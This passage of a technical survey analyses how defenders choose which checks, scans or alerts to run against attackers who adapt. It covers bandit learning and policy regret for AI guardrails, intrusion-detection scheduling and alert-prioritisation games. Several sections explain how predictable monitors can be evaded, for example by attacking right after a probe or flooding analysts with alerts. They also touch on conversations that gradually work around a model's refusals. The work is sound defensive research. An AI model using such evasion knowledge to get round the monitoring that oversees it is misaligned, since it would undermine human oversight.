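Setting *g* to 100 lowers the bound to about 31. The game value would give 36 detections, so Exp3 guarantees only about 5. The same calculation for larger numbers of attacks, with *g* always equal to that number, gives:

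| Attacks | 36% of attacks | Bound on regret | Guaranteed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 31 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 360 | 98 | 262 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 310 | 3,290 |
| 100,000 | 36,000 | 979 | 35,021 |

With fewer than about 74 attacks, the bound guarantees nothing. Adding checks weakens the guarantee. With ten checks and 100 attacks, the bound rises to about 126, more than the number of attacks.

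The bound doesn't depend on the number of harmless requests if those requests never earn a reward, so in practice someone has to review the flags before Exp3 counts them. If the best check also flags 1,000 harmless requests and Exp3 counts all flags as detections, *g* has to be at least 1,100. The bound is then about 103 flags, and a learner that collects many flags may still catch few attacks.

The designer also has to guess the number of attacks correctly. If the guess, *g*, is too high, γ is too low and Exp3 learns too slowly. Exp3.1 doesn't need the guess, but its regret bound is over 100 detections even if the best check would have caught only 36 attacks.

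### Policy regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed check facing the same attacks. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that when attackers adapt, this comparison describes an impossible situation in which they respond to the learner's choices while the service runs the fixed check. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner with how the fixed check would have performed if the service had run it from the start and attackers had responded to it.

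Let ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss on request *t* if the service has run the checks x₁ to xₜ so far. The loss is 1 for a missed attack and 0 otherwise. If the learner's actual choices are X₁, X₂ and so on, its regret compared with check *y* over T requests is

ordinary: E[Σ ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − E[Σ ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy: E[Σ ℓₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y)

where E is the average over the learner's random draws, and *y* is the check that makes the regret largest. Against oblivious attackers the two are the same. Counting misses instead of detections matters here because a defence that drives attackers away has few detections.

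A learner can have low ordinary regret because of how attackers react to its choices. If running check A makes attackers switch to attacks that no check catches, running A every time gives an ordinary regret of zero, since check B would have missed the same attacks. The policy regret could still be large, because attackers might have behaved differently if B had been run every time.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every attacker with unlimited memory. Applied to guardrails, their proof considers attackers who know the learner's algorithm, and so know which of the two checks is more likely to run on the first request. Suppose it is A, which then has a probability of at least 50%. The attackers send only attacks that no check catches if A runs first, and never attack if B runs first.

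The service therefore has at least a 50% chance of missing an attack on every later request, and nothing it does after the first request changes that. Running B from the start would have missed no attacks, so policy regret is at least about T/2 and the average loss per request never shrinks. Ordinary regret is zero, because both checks would have missed the same attacks.

Exp3 also fails against an opponent who copies it. The opponent runs the same calculations on the service's choices and results, then sets each check's loss, which can be a fraction, equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. If Exp3 would choose A with probability 70%, A's loss is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. This pushes Exp3 towards B until both probabilities settle near 50%, where it loses about half a point per request. If the service had run A every time, the opponent's copy of Exp3 would have shifted away from A, and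 A's losses would have shrunk towards zero.

### Holding a choice for a block of requests

Both of these attackers use the whole history. If attackers remember only the checks that ran on the last *m* requests, a simple change to the algorithm keeps policy regret low. Arora and colleagues divide the requests into blocks longer than *m* and run the same check throughout each block. Exp3 chooses the check at the start of the block, receives the average result at the end and treats the block as one round.

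After the first *m* requests of a block, attackers remember only the current check, so they act exactly as they would if it had been running from the beginning. Only those first *m* requests can distort the comparison. With blocks of length τ, policy regret is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

where R(J) is the bound on ordinary regret for J rounds. Short blocks mean more changes of check, and each change can distort another *m* requests. Long blocks leave Exp3 with few rounds to learn from. The best length grows in proportion to T^(1/3), which makes policy regret grow in proportion to T^(2/3).

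This is much worse than the ordinary regret of Exp3, which grows as √T. For two checks, a million requests and attackers who remember ten requests, the recommended block length is 47 and the bound is about 235,000 missed attacks. The recommendation doesn't use *m*, so a designer who knew that *m* was 10 could reduce the bound to about 87,000 by using blocks of 345 requests. The bound for ordinary regret is 3,100.

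Real attackers will probably remember far more than ten requests. If they remember one day, the same formula applies with days in place of requests and loss averaged over each day. Over a year, the best block length is five days. The bound allows a loss equal to missing every attack on 211 of the 365 days, even if every request is an attack.

Better algorithms can't improve the rate by much. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if the learner receives a one-point penalty every time it changes its choice. An opponent with a memory of one round can impose that penalty. In the proof, all the options' losses rise and fall together at random, but one option is always slightly better. The learner sees only one loss per round, so it can't tell whether a low loss is due to the option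 or the round. To find the better option, it has to switch and compare the losses before and after, which adds a penalty each time.

Even if the learner sees the results of all the checks on each request, an opponent with limited memory can still force this rate when the size of the losses can drift (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013, *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*). If switching costs are the only way past choices affect the losses, seeing all the results brings the rate back to √T.

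*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) finds the exact rate for switching costs when the learner doesn't see every option's result, and shows that simple blocks are slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to results close to a switch, which are the most informative about the difference between two options. For two checks and a million requests, this lowers the rate by a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the losses themselves don't depend on the learner's choices.

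Holding one check for a whole block also makes the service predictable. In the two-check example, attackers who notice that A is running can send type Y until the block ends, and the service catches none of it. If the service drew a new check for each request in the right proportions, it would catch 36%. The policy regret bound doesn't rule this out, because running A from the start would have caught nothing either.

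A service could fix this by having Exp3 choose among the six mixes of checks in the earlier table instead of among single checks. Exp3 would keep the same mix for a whole block, but the service would still draw a new check from it for every request. If attackers respond to each mix with the type that evades it best, the 40% row gives the best results and Exp3 gradually chooses it more often. Using six options instead of two roughly doubles the policy regret bound.

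### Would attackers reward a constant defence?

Policy regret is highest when attackers would have held back against a service that never changed its check. In the impossibility proof, the attackers give up forever if B runs first, even though type X attacks would get past B every time. The opponent who copies Exp3 makes A more effective the longer A runs, whereas someone trying to get past the checks would make it less effective.

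Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. They argue that a realistic opponent pursues its own interests and doesn't set out to make the learner's regret large. They prove that if both sides use learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret and change their behaviour gradually, as Exp3 does, both also have low policy regret.

The two-check example supports the objection. If the service always ran A, attackers would send only type Y, and if it always ran B, they would send only type X, so it would catch nothing either way. Exp3 catches about 36% or more, so it does better than either check alone, and its policy regret is negative. If the comparison also includes fixed mixes, the best mix catches 36%, and the ordinary regret bound already puts Exp3 close to that.

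*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) makes the same point more generally. When the opponent always picks the most damaging response to the learner's current policy, policy regret is the shortfall from the game value. A service that faces such attackers has little reason to accept the added drawbacks of block-wise learning.

However, a constant defence can make attackers give up, because attacks take effort and a service may ban the accounts that send them. Suppose attackers would leave after a month of steady detections but stay if a few attacks succeed each week. Ordinary regret leaves out this benefit of a constant defence, because it compares defences on the same sequence of attacks.

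*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both cooperate at first and then copy each other's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Attackers and defenders have less to gain from cooperating, so the effect is probably smaller for guardrails, but it won't be zero if attackers can go elsewhere.

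Liu and colleagues also criticise the assumptions that make policy regret manageable. The 2018 result requires opponents to react very little to recent play, whereas attackers who share a working jailbreak online could change a service's traffic within hours. Limited memory is also a stronger assumption than it seems. If attackers remember only yesterday but repeat whatever worked then, one early success can affect their behaviour for months, even after they have forgotten it.

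### Faster learning in Markov games

Block-wise learning allows for attackers' responses to change in almost any way, but learners can do better if those responses follow a fixed rule. Researchers have studied this case in Markov games, where the situation changes at each step depending on what both sides do. One example is a long conversation in which an attacker gradually works around a model's refusals. The learner sets a policy for each episode (here, one conversation), and the opponent responds.

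Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that these games can be hard to learn even when the opponent has a short memory. If the opponent's response rule can change between episodes, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. If the rule is fixed but similar policies can lead to completely different responses, the learner may have to try almost every policy. They achieve policy regret that grows at a rate of √T by requiring both a fixed rule and similar responses to similar policies.

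*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, June 2026) extended the √T rate to games in which neither side sees the full situation. Its algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the past data, each describing both the environment and the opponent's responses. For each period, it picks the policy with the best result under any one of those models. The first period lasts up to 2 episodes, the next up to 4, then up to 8, and so on. After each change of policy, the algorithm discards the first few episodes while the opponent adjusts.

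The algorithm ends a period early if the new data contradict the model behind the current policy. This test is essential because choosing the most promising model favours policies for which there is little data. Without it, the algorithm could keep using a bad policy for a fixed share of all episodes.

For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, although the constants in the bounds can be large. The √T rate doesn't contradict the proof by Dekel and colleagues, because the opponent in that proof can vary the losses arbitrarily over time. It is also the best possible rate in T, since the learner has to find the best policy by trial and error even if the opponent never reacts.

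Arora also allows the opponent's memory to fade gradually instead of stopping after a fixed number of episodes. In a run of 10,000 episodes, if each past episode counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the algorithm has to discard about 100 episodes after every policy change.

Using this method for guardrails would be difficult. Choosing the best policy is computationally hard in general, even if the service knows exactly how the game works. The learner's reward must also depend only on what it can observe, so it can't include harm from attacks that nobody notices. An attacker who discovers a new type of jailbreak may also stop following the response rule that the algorithm learned over thousands of episodes.

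## Choosing which parts of a network to scan when the attacker learns too

An intrusion detection system looks for attackers who have broken into a computer network. It usually can't scan every machine all the time, so it must choose where to look, much as an AI service with a monitoring budget has to choose which checks to run. Some researchers have tested bandit algorithms on this problem against simulated attackers that also use them.

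### Probing on a schedule when attacks are random

*Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks* (Liu and Zhao, 2011) studies a simpler case in which attackers don't react. A network has N components, such as servers or subnets, and the system can probe K of them at each step. Attackers compromise each component at random, independently of the others. A compromised component does a fixed amount of damage per step until a probe finds it and triggers a repair.

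The probability *p*(*t*) that a component is compromised depends only on the number of steps *t* since its last probe. If attackers succeed with probability *q* at each step, *p*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ.

Finding the exact best schedule takes far too long for a large network. Liu and Zhao instead give each component a score called a Whittle index, which depends only on that component. Imagine paying the system a fee for every step on which it leaves a component alone. The index is the lowest fee that makes skipping the component as good as probing it, and the system probes the K components with the highest indices. For a component that was healthy at its last probe *t* steps ago and costs *c* per step when compromised, the index is

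*c* × [*p*(*t* + 1)(*t* + *p*(*t*)) / (1 + *p*(*t* + 1) − *p*(*t*)) − (*p*(1) + … + *p*(*t*))]

Suppose a laptop has an 80% chance of being compromised each hour and causes a loss of 1 per hour while compromised, while a server has a 10% chance and causes a loss of 5. Both were healthy two hours ago. The laptop's expected loss is now 0.96 per hour and the server's is 0.95, so a one-step-ahead rule would probe the laptop. But the laptop's index is 1.09 and the server's is 1.30. The server comes first because a repaired laptop would probably be compromised again within an hour.

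This rule can leave a component permanently unprobed. With three such servers and one probe per hour, the system soon stops probing the laptop, because the laptop's index never exceeds 1.25 and the server that has waited longest always scores higher. That is sensible if the attack probabilities are right, but the system would never detect a change in them.

If all the components are identical, the rule becomes a queue. The system probes the K components at the front, then moves them to the back, placing any it has just repaired last. (The paper's wording appears to reverse the order of repaired and healthy components, but its formula gives the order described here.) The system doesn't need to know the attack probabilities to use the queue, and Liu and Zhao prove that the queue is optimal.

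The schedule is also completely predictable. With ten components and two probes per step, the defender probes each component every five steps. An attacker who works this out can break in right after a probe and have almost five steps before the next one. The optimality proof doesn't cover such attackers because it assumes that attacks don't depend on the schedule.

### When both sides learn

*Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Wang and Masoud, 2021) models attacks on connected vehicles, whose many sensors and control units give attackers many ways in. At each step, the attacker compromises one of N locations and the defender scans several. The defender earns 1 if it scans the compromised location; otherwise, the attacker earns 1. Each side sees only its own results. The attacker runs Exp3, the randomised bandit algorithm from the previous section.

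Exp3 makes one choice at a time, so the defender needs an extension. An earlier algorithm, Exp3.M, picks a fixed number of locations. Wang and Masoud's Exp3.M-VP ("variable plays") lets the number change at every step, for example because the vehicle has less computing power to spare. With M scans available, it scans location *i* with probability

M × [(1 − η) wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N) + η/N]

where *w* is a location's weight and η controls exploration. This is the Exp3 formula multiplied by M, so the result can exceed 1. Suppose there are ten locations, η is 0.1 and one location has half the total weight. The formula gives that location a probability of 46% with one scan, 92% with two and 138% with three.

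In the last case, the algorithm lowers the weight for that step until the probability is exactly 100%. If the other nine locations have equal weights, each then has a 22% chance of getting one of the two remaining scans. The algorithm doesn't update a capped location's weight after that step, whatever the scan finds. It updates the other weights much as Exp3 does.

If the number of scans stays between *a* and *b*, the stated bound on regret over T steps is

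2 √(1 + (e − 2)*b*/*a*) × √(*b*TN ln(N/*b*))

The bound compares the defender with one who always scans the locations that attackers choose most often over the whole period, as many as each step allows. With ten locations, one to three scans per step and 100,000 steps, the bound is about 6,750 detections. With exactly two scans at every step, it would be about 4,700. The proof has a gap when the number of scans varies, because at one point it replaces the actual number with the maximum. A corrected version gives a weaker guarantee that is still enough for the long-run payoffs below.

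If the defender scans an average of ν of the N locations per step, its average payoff approaches ν/N and the attacker's approaches (N − ν)/N. Wang and Masoud simulated ten locations for 100,000 steps, with one to three scans per step and an average of two. The payoffs soon settled near 0.2 for the defender and 0.8 for the attacker.

A defender who scanned two locations at random would also catch 20% of attacks, whatever the attacker did, and an attacker who chose locations at random would also escape 80% of the time. So when all locations are equally valuable and both sides learn, the defender does no better in the long run than by scanning at random.

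Learning helps when attacks are concentrated in a few places. Wang and Masoud also used data from a real car, recorded while someone injected false messages into its internal network. Only two of the 26 message types carried attacks. Exp3.M-VP, averaging two scans per step, identified both after about 3,500 steps, and its average reward eventually matched that of Exp3.M with three scans. However, the attacks were recorded beforehand, so they couldn't move to other message types once the defender found them.

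Wang and Masoud conclude that a defender facing a learning attacker should add resources. Raising the average from two scans to three would raise the detection rate in the simulated game from 20% to 30%. The other option is to make locations less valuable to attackers. If the attacker uses the K most valuable locations, with values μ₁ to μ_K, and the defender always makes M scans, the attacker's average gain at equilibrium is

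(K − M) / (1/μ₁ + … + 1/μ_K)

With ten locations worth 1 each and two scans, the attacker's expected gain is 0.8. Halving the value of five locations lowers it to 0.6. The attacker then uses only the other five, so the defender should concentrate its scans there.

### When changing targets has a cost

*SpecWatch* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) studies a monitor that looks for misuse of shared radio channels, such as impersonating a channel's licence holder. Each of the monitor's radios can listen to only one channel at a time, and switching channels causes delays and lost data. The monitor has no prior information about how the misusers behave.

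With two radios and ten channels, there are 45 possible pairs of channels. SpecWatch treats each pair as an arm and keeps the same pair for a batch of time slots, like the block-wise version of Exp3. It also uses each channel's result to update every pair that includes that channel.

One version, SpecWatch-II, has an expected regret, including switching costs, of at most

3 (½ S ln S)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

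where S is the number of possible pairs and T is the number of slots. The T^(2/3) rate matches the lower limit that Dekel and colleagues proved for bandits with switching costs. SpecWatch-III limits the regret of a single run, with a probability that the designer chooses.

These bounds are weak at the scale of the simulations, which had 50,000 slots, two misusers and a reward of 0.3 for each channel where the monitor detected misuse. The SpecWatch-II bound is about 18,000 units of reward. If both misusers picked channels at random, a monitor that listened to the same pair of channels throughout would earn about 5,000. Even at the 50% confidence level that Li and colleagues chose for SpecWatch-III, the bound is more than the 30,000 units that a perfect monitor could earn.

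The simulation results looked better. Averaged over 100 runs, regret per slot fell as the number of slots grew, and batches of roughly T^(1/3) slots (about 37) worked best. The monitor earned by far the most against misusers who never changed channel. It earned less, and similar amounts, against two kinds of random misusers and against adaptive ones, who ran a modified version of SpecWatch to avoid detection. As in the vehicle game, attackers seem to have gained little by learning instead of choosing at random.

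Batches also delayed some detections. The first detection took longest for misusers who stayed on one channel, because a monitor that started on the wrong channels had to finish its batch before trying others.

### Allocating monitoring without learning

A defender who knows how accurate its sensors are can calculate a good random placement in advance. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2023) shows how to do this when the defender wants to minimise undetected attacks. In one example, a network has five nodes, each able to monitor its own group of components. The attacker can hit ten components, and the defender has four sensors that detect 90%, 50%, 40% and 20% of the attacks they monitor.

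At equilibrium, the three best sensors rotate at random among the three largest nodes. Each of those nodes has a detection rate of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 60%. The table compares this with keeping each sensor at a fixed node, assuming the attacker knows the detection rates.

| Node | Components | Detection rate with rotation | Detection rate with fixed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 90% |
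| 2 | 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Attacks missed out of 10** | | **5.4** | **6.5** |

With fixed sensors, the attacker avoids node 1, which wastes the best sensor. The attacker always hits node 5, but it never gets a sensor in either case because a sensor there could catch at most one attack.

Like the fixed mix of checks in the previous section, this plan needs no past detections and still works if the attacker knows the probabilities, but it can't take advantage of a careless attacker.

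The exact solution applies when each component has only one possible sensor location. For overlapping locations, McCann and Dahan use an approximation. They tested it on the layout of a Kentucky distribution network with 420 possible sensor locations and 492 vulnerable components. The approximation took 0.11 seconds and came close to the best possible detection rate against one attack, although the gap grew as they added sensors.

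Pădurean, Genge and Bolboacă (2026), in *Resource-Aware Layered Intrusion Detection Allocation Model*, take the attack probabilities as given. They use an integer program to assign each device one of four monitoring depths, which detect 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of attacks and use 1, 2, 4 and 7 units of the budget. The program maximises the sum of importance × attack probability × detection rate across devices without exceeding the budget. Devices 2, 3 and 4 must get at least the second depth, and device 2 can get at most the third.

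Solving the program for their six illustrative devices and a budget of 25 gives this allocation:

| Device | Importance | Assumed attack probability | Depth | Importance × share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 57.9% | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5% | 2 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 10 | 51.7% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 7 | 71.0% | 3 | 1.40 |

An attacker who knows this allocation and values devices by their importance would choose device 3, to which the program assigns the lowest attack probability. Swapping the depths of devices 2 and 3 takes no extra resources and lowers the attacker's best result from 2.5 to 1.5. The program doesn't make the swap because its attack probabilities don't depend on the allocation. Pădurean and colleagues leave uncertainty about those probabilities to future work.

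### Attackers who know the defender's policy

None of these tests involved a live attacker, and all were simulated or illustrative except for the replayed car data. An attacker running Exp3 is also weaker than one who knows the defender's scanning probabilities, because it has to find neglected locations by trial and error instead of going straight to the least-scanned one. In the vehicle game, the defender's low regret would hold even the informed attacker to about 80% in the long run, but that attacker could do better while the defender was still learning.

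A defender who reacts too strongly helps such attackers. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) simulates a defender who moves protection to the nodes attacked in the previous round. This weakens other nodes, and an attacker who always plays optimally exploits them.

In theory, gradual changes work better. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models an attacker who sees how the defender has divided its budget before choosing a route into the network. Spending on a route makes it more expensive to attack. The defender gradually shifts money towards routes that have been attacked, and the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been under the best fixed allocation. With ten equally hard-to-defend routes and 1,000 attacks, the average profit per attack exceeds that level by at most about 4% of the defence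 budget. This result assumes that the defender can observe every attack, survive it and move money freely.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who see the defender's current probabilities of protecting each target, then attack the targets that benefit them most. The number of attackers and the number of targets each one hits can change every round. If the defender always picks the strategy that would have worked best against past attacks, its choices are predictable, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Adding random noise to the past attack counts reduces the growth to √T. This regret resembles policy regret for attackers who react only to the current probabilities.

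A second algorithm achieves the same rate when the defender sees only the total number of attacks on each target. But for ten targets and one type of attacker, it may have to compare up to 6.4 billion strategies. Both algorithms also require the defender to know how much attackers gain from each target and to find out about successful attacks afterwards, which an AI service often can't do.

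## Choosing which intrusion alerts to investigate

When an intrusion detection system raises an alert, someone usually has to investigate to find out whether an attack took place. Most alerts are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security centre where real attacks accounted for only about 0.01% of daily alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and trigger more than 30,000 alerts, and the hospital's privacy officers can investigate only some of them. An AI service that sends flagged conversations to human reviewers has the same problem.

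### Why a fixed order is easy to evade

Many security teams investigate alerts in order of severity. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to model attackers who work out the order and choose attacks accordingly. It tested its method on the Vanderbilt records. Three of the alert types there flag employees who open the record of someone who shares their surname, works in their department or lives within a quarter of a mile of them. In the sample, these produced about 2,700, 2,500 and 2,500 false alerts a day, respectively.

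Suppose the privacy officers can investigate 5,000 alerts a day and always take the types in that order. The first two types use up all 5,000 investigations, so an employee can look up a neighbour who is neither a relative nor a colleague without being caught. If the officers instead start with the neighbour alerts on half of the days, chosen at random, they catch at least half of these cases.

Laszka and colleagues choose a probability for each order in which to investigate alert types, assuming that attackers know these probabilities. Finding the best answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and even seven alert types have 5,040 possible orders. The researchers' shortcut starts with a few orders and keeps adding one that improves the result. On artificial problems with seven types, the shortcut took under 17 seconds, while the exact method took over nine minutes and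 had only slightly lower losses.

In that model, the officers finish one type of alert before they start the next. Yan and colleagues also cap the budget for each type, so a type with many false alarms can't use up the whole budget. Both methods choose the order before the day's alerts arrive and plan for only one period.

### The alert prioritisation game

In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019), the attacker and defender both react to the alerts waiting to be investigated. In each period, normal activity first triggers false alerts. The attacker sees how many alerts of each type there are and launches one or more attacks, which trigger more alerts. The defender then sees the new totals, but not which alerts came from attacks, and chooses how many of each type to investigate.

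The attacker also knows the defender's policy, including its probabilities, and which alerts the defender investigated in the past. Only the outcome of the current random draw is hidden from the attacker. Real attackers would usually know less, which could only help the defender.

Both sides have a budget. If investigating an alert of type *t* costs C_t and launching attack *a* costs E_a, then in each period

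sum of C_t × (alerts of type *t* investigated) ≤ B

sum of E_a over the attacks launched ≤ D

where B is the defender's budget and D is the attacker's. The defender detects an attack by investigating any one of the alerts it raised. Suppose there are N alerts of some type, S of them come from the attack, and the defender investigates *n* at random. The chance of missing all S is

C(N − S, *n*) / C(N, *n*)

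where C(N, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* alerts out of N. When S is small, this is roughly (1 − *n*/N)^S. If the attack raises several types of alert, the chances of missing it multiply.

For example, one attack in the study exploits Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks data from a server's memory. The attack raises four "bad-unknown" alerts and ten "not-suspicious" ones. A typical period also has 1,600 false "bad-unknown" alerts and 17,400 false "not-suspicious" ones. Investigating 400 "bad-unknown" alerts detects the attack 68% of the time, compared with 21% for 400 "not-suspicious" alerts.

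An undetected attack causes a fixed loss to the defender and an equal gain to the attacker, so the game is zero-sum. Each period counts 5% less than the one before. The defender wants the random policy with the smallest worst-case loss. In the two-check example, that policy was to run check A 40% of the time, which secured the game value.

### Training both sides with a double oracle

A policy has to specify what to do for every possible combination of alert counts, so no one can list all the policies and solve the game directly. Tong and colleagues use the double-oracle method, which builds up a small set of good policies:

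1. Give each side one simple policy that divides its budget evenly.
2. Simulate every pairing of the policies found so far, then find the best random mix for each side. A standard technique called linear programming does this quickly.
3. For each side, look for a best response, meaning the policy that does best against the opponent's current mix.
4. Add the new policies and return to step 2. Stop when neither side can improve noticeably.

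In the two-check example, we could start with only check A and type X. The attacker's best response to A is type Y, and the defender's best response to Y is check B. Solving the game with both checks and both types gives the 40% mix, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

Tong and colleagues find the best responses by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulator. Each side has one neural network that chooses actions and another that estimates how good those actions are, so that the first can improve. The defender's action-choosing network outputs the share of the budget for each alert type, and the attacker's action-choosing network outputs a probability for each attack. At the start of each simulated game, the opponent draws one policy from its mix and keeps it until the end.

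The method must finish if the number of policies is finite, but the conference version of *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2020) calls this guarantee "vacuous" for a game of this size. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games. In these experiments, training stopped after fewer than 15 rounds, when the learner found no better policy. Because the best responses were only approximate, a better policy may still have existed.

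### The network intrusion study

The first test used Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, and CICIDS2017, a set of network traffic recorded from 10 ordinary desktop computers and five laptops that launched attacks. Tong and colleagues divided time into 30-minute periods and multiplied the average number of false alerts by 100 to simulate a larger network.

The experiments left out one of the eight attack classes because it raised no alerts, so Suricata could never detect it. They also left out three of the ten most common alert types, which only attacks triggered, because a defender should always investigate those. The remaining seven types produced an average of 91,800 false alerts per period. In the main tests, the defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500 alerts.

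The trained policy's losses were about 50% lower than those from dividing the budget evenly among the alert types. The even split did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

The fixed priorities did so badly because Suricata gives top priority to two of the seven alert types, which together produce an average of 48,100 false alerts per period. A defender with a budget of 1,000 uses it all on these two types, and four of the seven attacks raise no alerts of either type. The detection rates below are calculated from the paper's averages for one attack at a time, assuming that the defender picks at random among alerts with equal priority.

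| Attack | Cost to attacker | Loss if missed | Detected with fixed priorities | Detected with even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 120 | 3.6 | 0% | Almost 100% |
| Botnet | 60 | 6.0 | 70% | Over 98% |
| Denial of service | 74 | 4.0 | 40% | 58% |
| Heartbleed | 20 | 3.6 | 0% | 37% |
| Infiltration | 52 | 1.4 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Port scan | 80 | 1.4 | 0% | Almost 100% |
| Web attack | 62 | 2.7 | 0% | 43% |

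In the main test, the attacker had a budget of 120. Against fixed priorities, it could launch Heartbleed and a web attack in every period, using 82 of its budget, and cause a loss of 6.3 with no risk of detection. Against the even split, its best pair was Heartbleed and denial of service, with an expected loss of about 4.0.

Tong and colleagues point out that fixed priorities also ignore which alerts each attack raises. A brute-force attack produces 1,230 alerts of a type that averages 7,200 false alerts, so investigating 30 alerts of that type detects the attack 99% of the time. Suricata's priorities rank that type below the 48,100 other alerts.

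A defender probably won't know the attacker's budget. When Tong and colleagues trained the policy for a budget of 120 and the real one was 60 or 180, losses were only about 5% higher than when they trained it for the correct budget. The policy also beat the alternatives against two simpler attackers, one that spread its budget evenly and one that always chose the most damaging attacks its budget allowed.

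### How good are the trained policies?

A much simpler plan might have done better than the trained policy. If the defender always investigated 600 "bad-unknown" alerts, 370 "policy-violation" alerts and 30 of the type that brute-force attacks trigger, the attacker's best pair of attacks would cause an expected loss of about 0.95, using the same averages. That is roughly three-quarters less than with the even split. It holds even if the attacker knows the plan, because the defender still picks alerts at random within each type. This rough calculation suggests that training stopped well short of the best policy.

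*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022), a follow-up study, supports the same conclusion. It used the same game and both datasets, but with a learning method that rewards policies for staying random, which encourages exploration. In the network study, losses were between 5% and 21% lower than with the earlier method when the defender knew the attacker's budget, and up to 30% lower when the defender guessed it wrong.

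Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same expected loss. The two methods had different losses, so at least one of them did not solve the game. Chavali and colleagues also trained the attacker with the new method, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker attacker.

### The card fraud study

The two earlier methods took too long to compute on the network data, so Tong and colleagues compared their method with them on a smaller problem. It used 284,807 card transactions, of which fewer than 0.2% were fraudulent. They grouped the frauds into types and trained classifiers to detect them. After they removed alert types that only fraud triggered, three types of fraud and three types of alert remained. False alerts of the three types averaged 10, 47 and 39 per half hour, and the defender could investigate between 10 and 30 alerts in total.

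The trained policy's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of any alternative. Both earlier methods sometimes did worse than an even split, even though both were designed for attackers who adapt.

Tong and colleagues attribute this to planning for a single period and ignoring the current alerts. The most common alert for the first type of fraud produces about ten false alarms in an average half hour. If only five such alerts arrive, a defender with a budget of 20 investigations can check them all and still have 15 left. An order chosen in advance can't take advantage of a quiet period like this.

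As in the network study, a wrong guess about the attacker's budget did little harm. It raised losses by less than 10%, and by less than 3% if the guess was too low.

Against the attacker that chose the most damaging frauds, the method by Yan and colleagues had lower losses than the trained policy, by 8% with a small defence budget and 13% with a large one. But with the large budget, an attacker that planned more carefully could raise that method's losses by nearly 18%.

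### Flooding the analysts with alerts

Attackers can also trigger large numbers of alerts to keep analysts busy. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested this attack on a learned policy that US defence agencies were considering. The policy decides when to call in extra staff. It doesn't rank alerts, because analysts investigate them in order of arrival.

The simulated centre received 1,919 alerts an hour, and its regular staff could process 1,920. Over two weeks, the defender could add up to 28,800 extra inspections. An average wait of up to four hours was acceptable, and anything longer counted as the red zone. The policy had learned from attacks that arrived at random, but Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could see the backlog and the defender's remaining budget.

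In 500 simulated runs, an attacker with a budget of 28,800 extra alerts and a daily limit never pushed the average wait above two hours. Without the daily limit, the attacker sent all of them in the first few hours, but the wait stayed below two hours 97% of the time and never exceeded three hours.

An attacker with 10% more alerts than the defender had extra inspections did far better, even with a daily limit, and kept the centre in the red zone for 22% of all hours. The attacker's alerts had risen only from 4.5% to 4.9% of ordinary traffic, which was about 645,000 alerts over the two weeks. This small increase was enough because the regular staff had almost no spare capacity. Once the defender had used up the extra inspections, the staff could reduce the backlog by only about one alert an hour.

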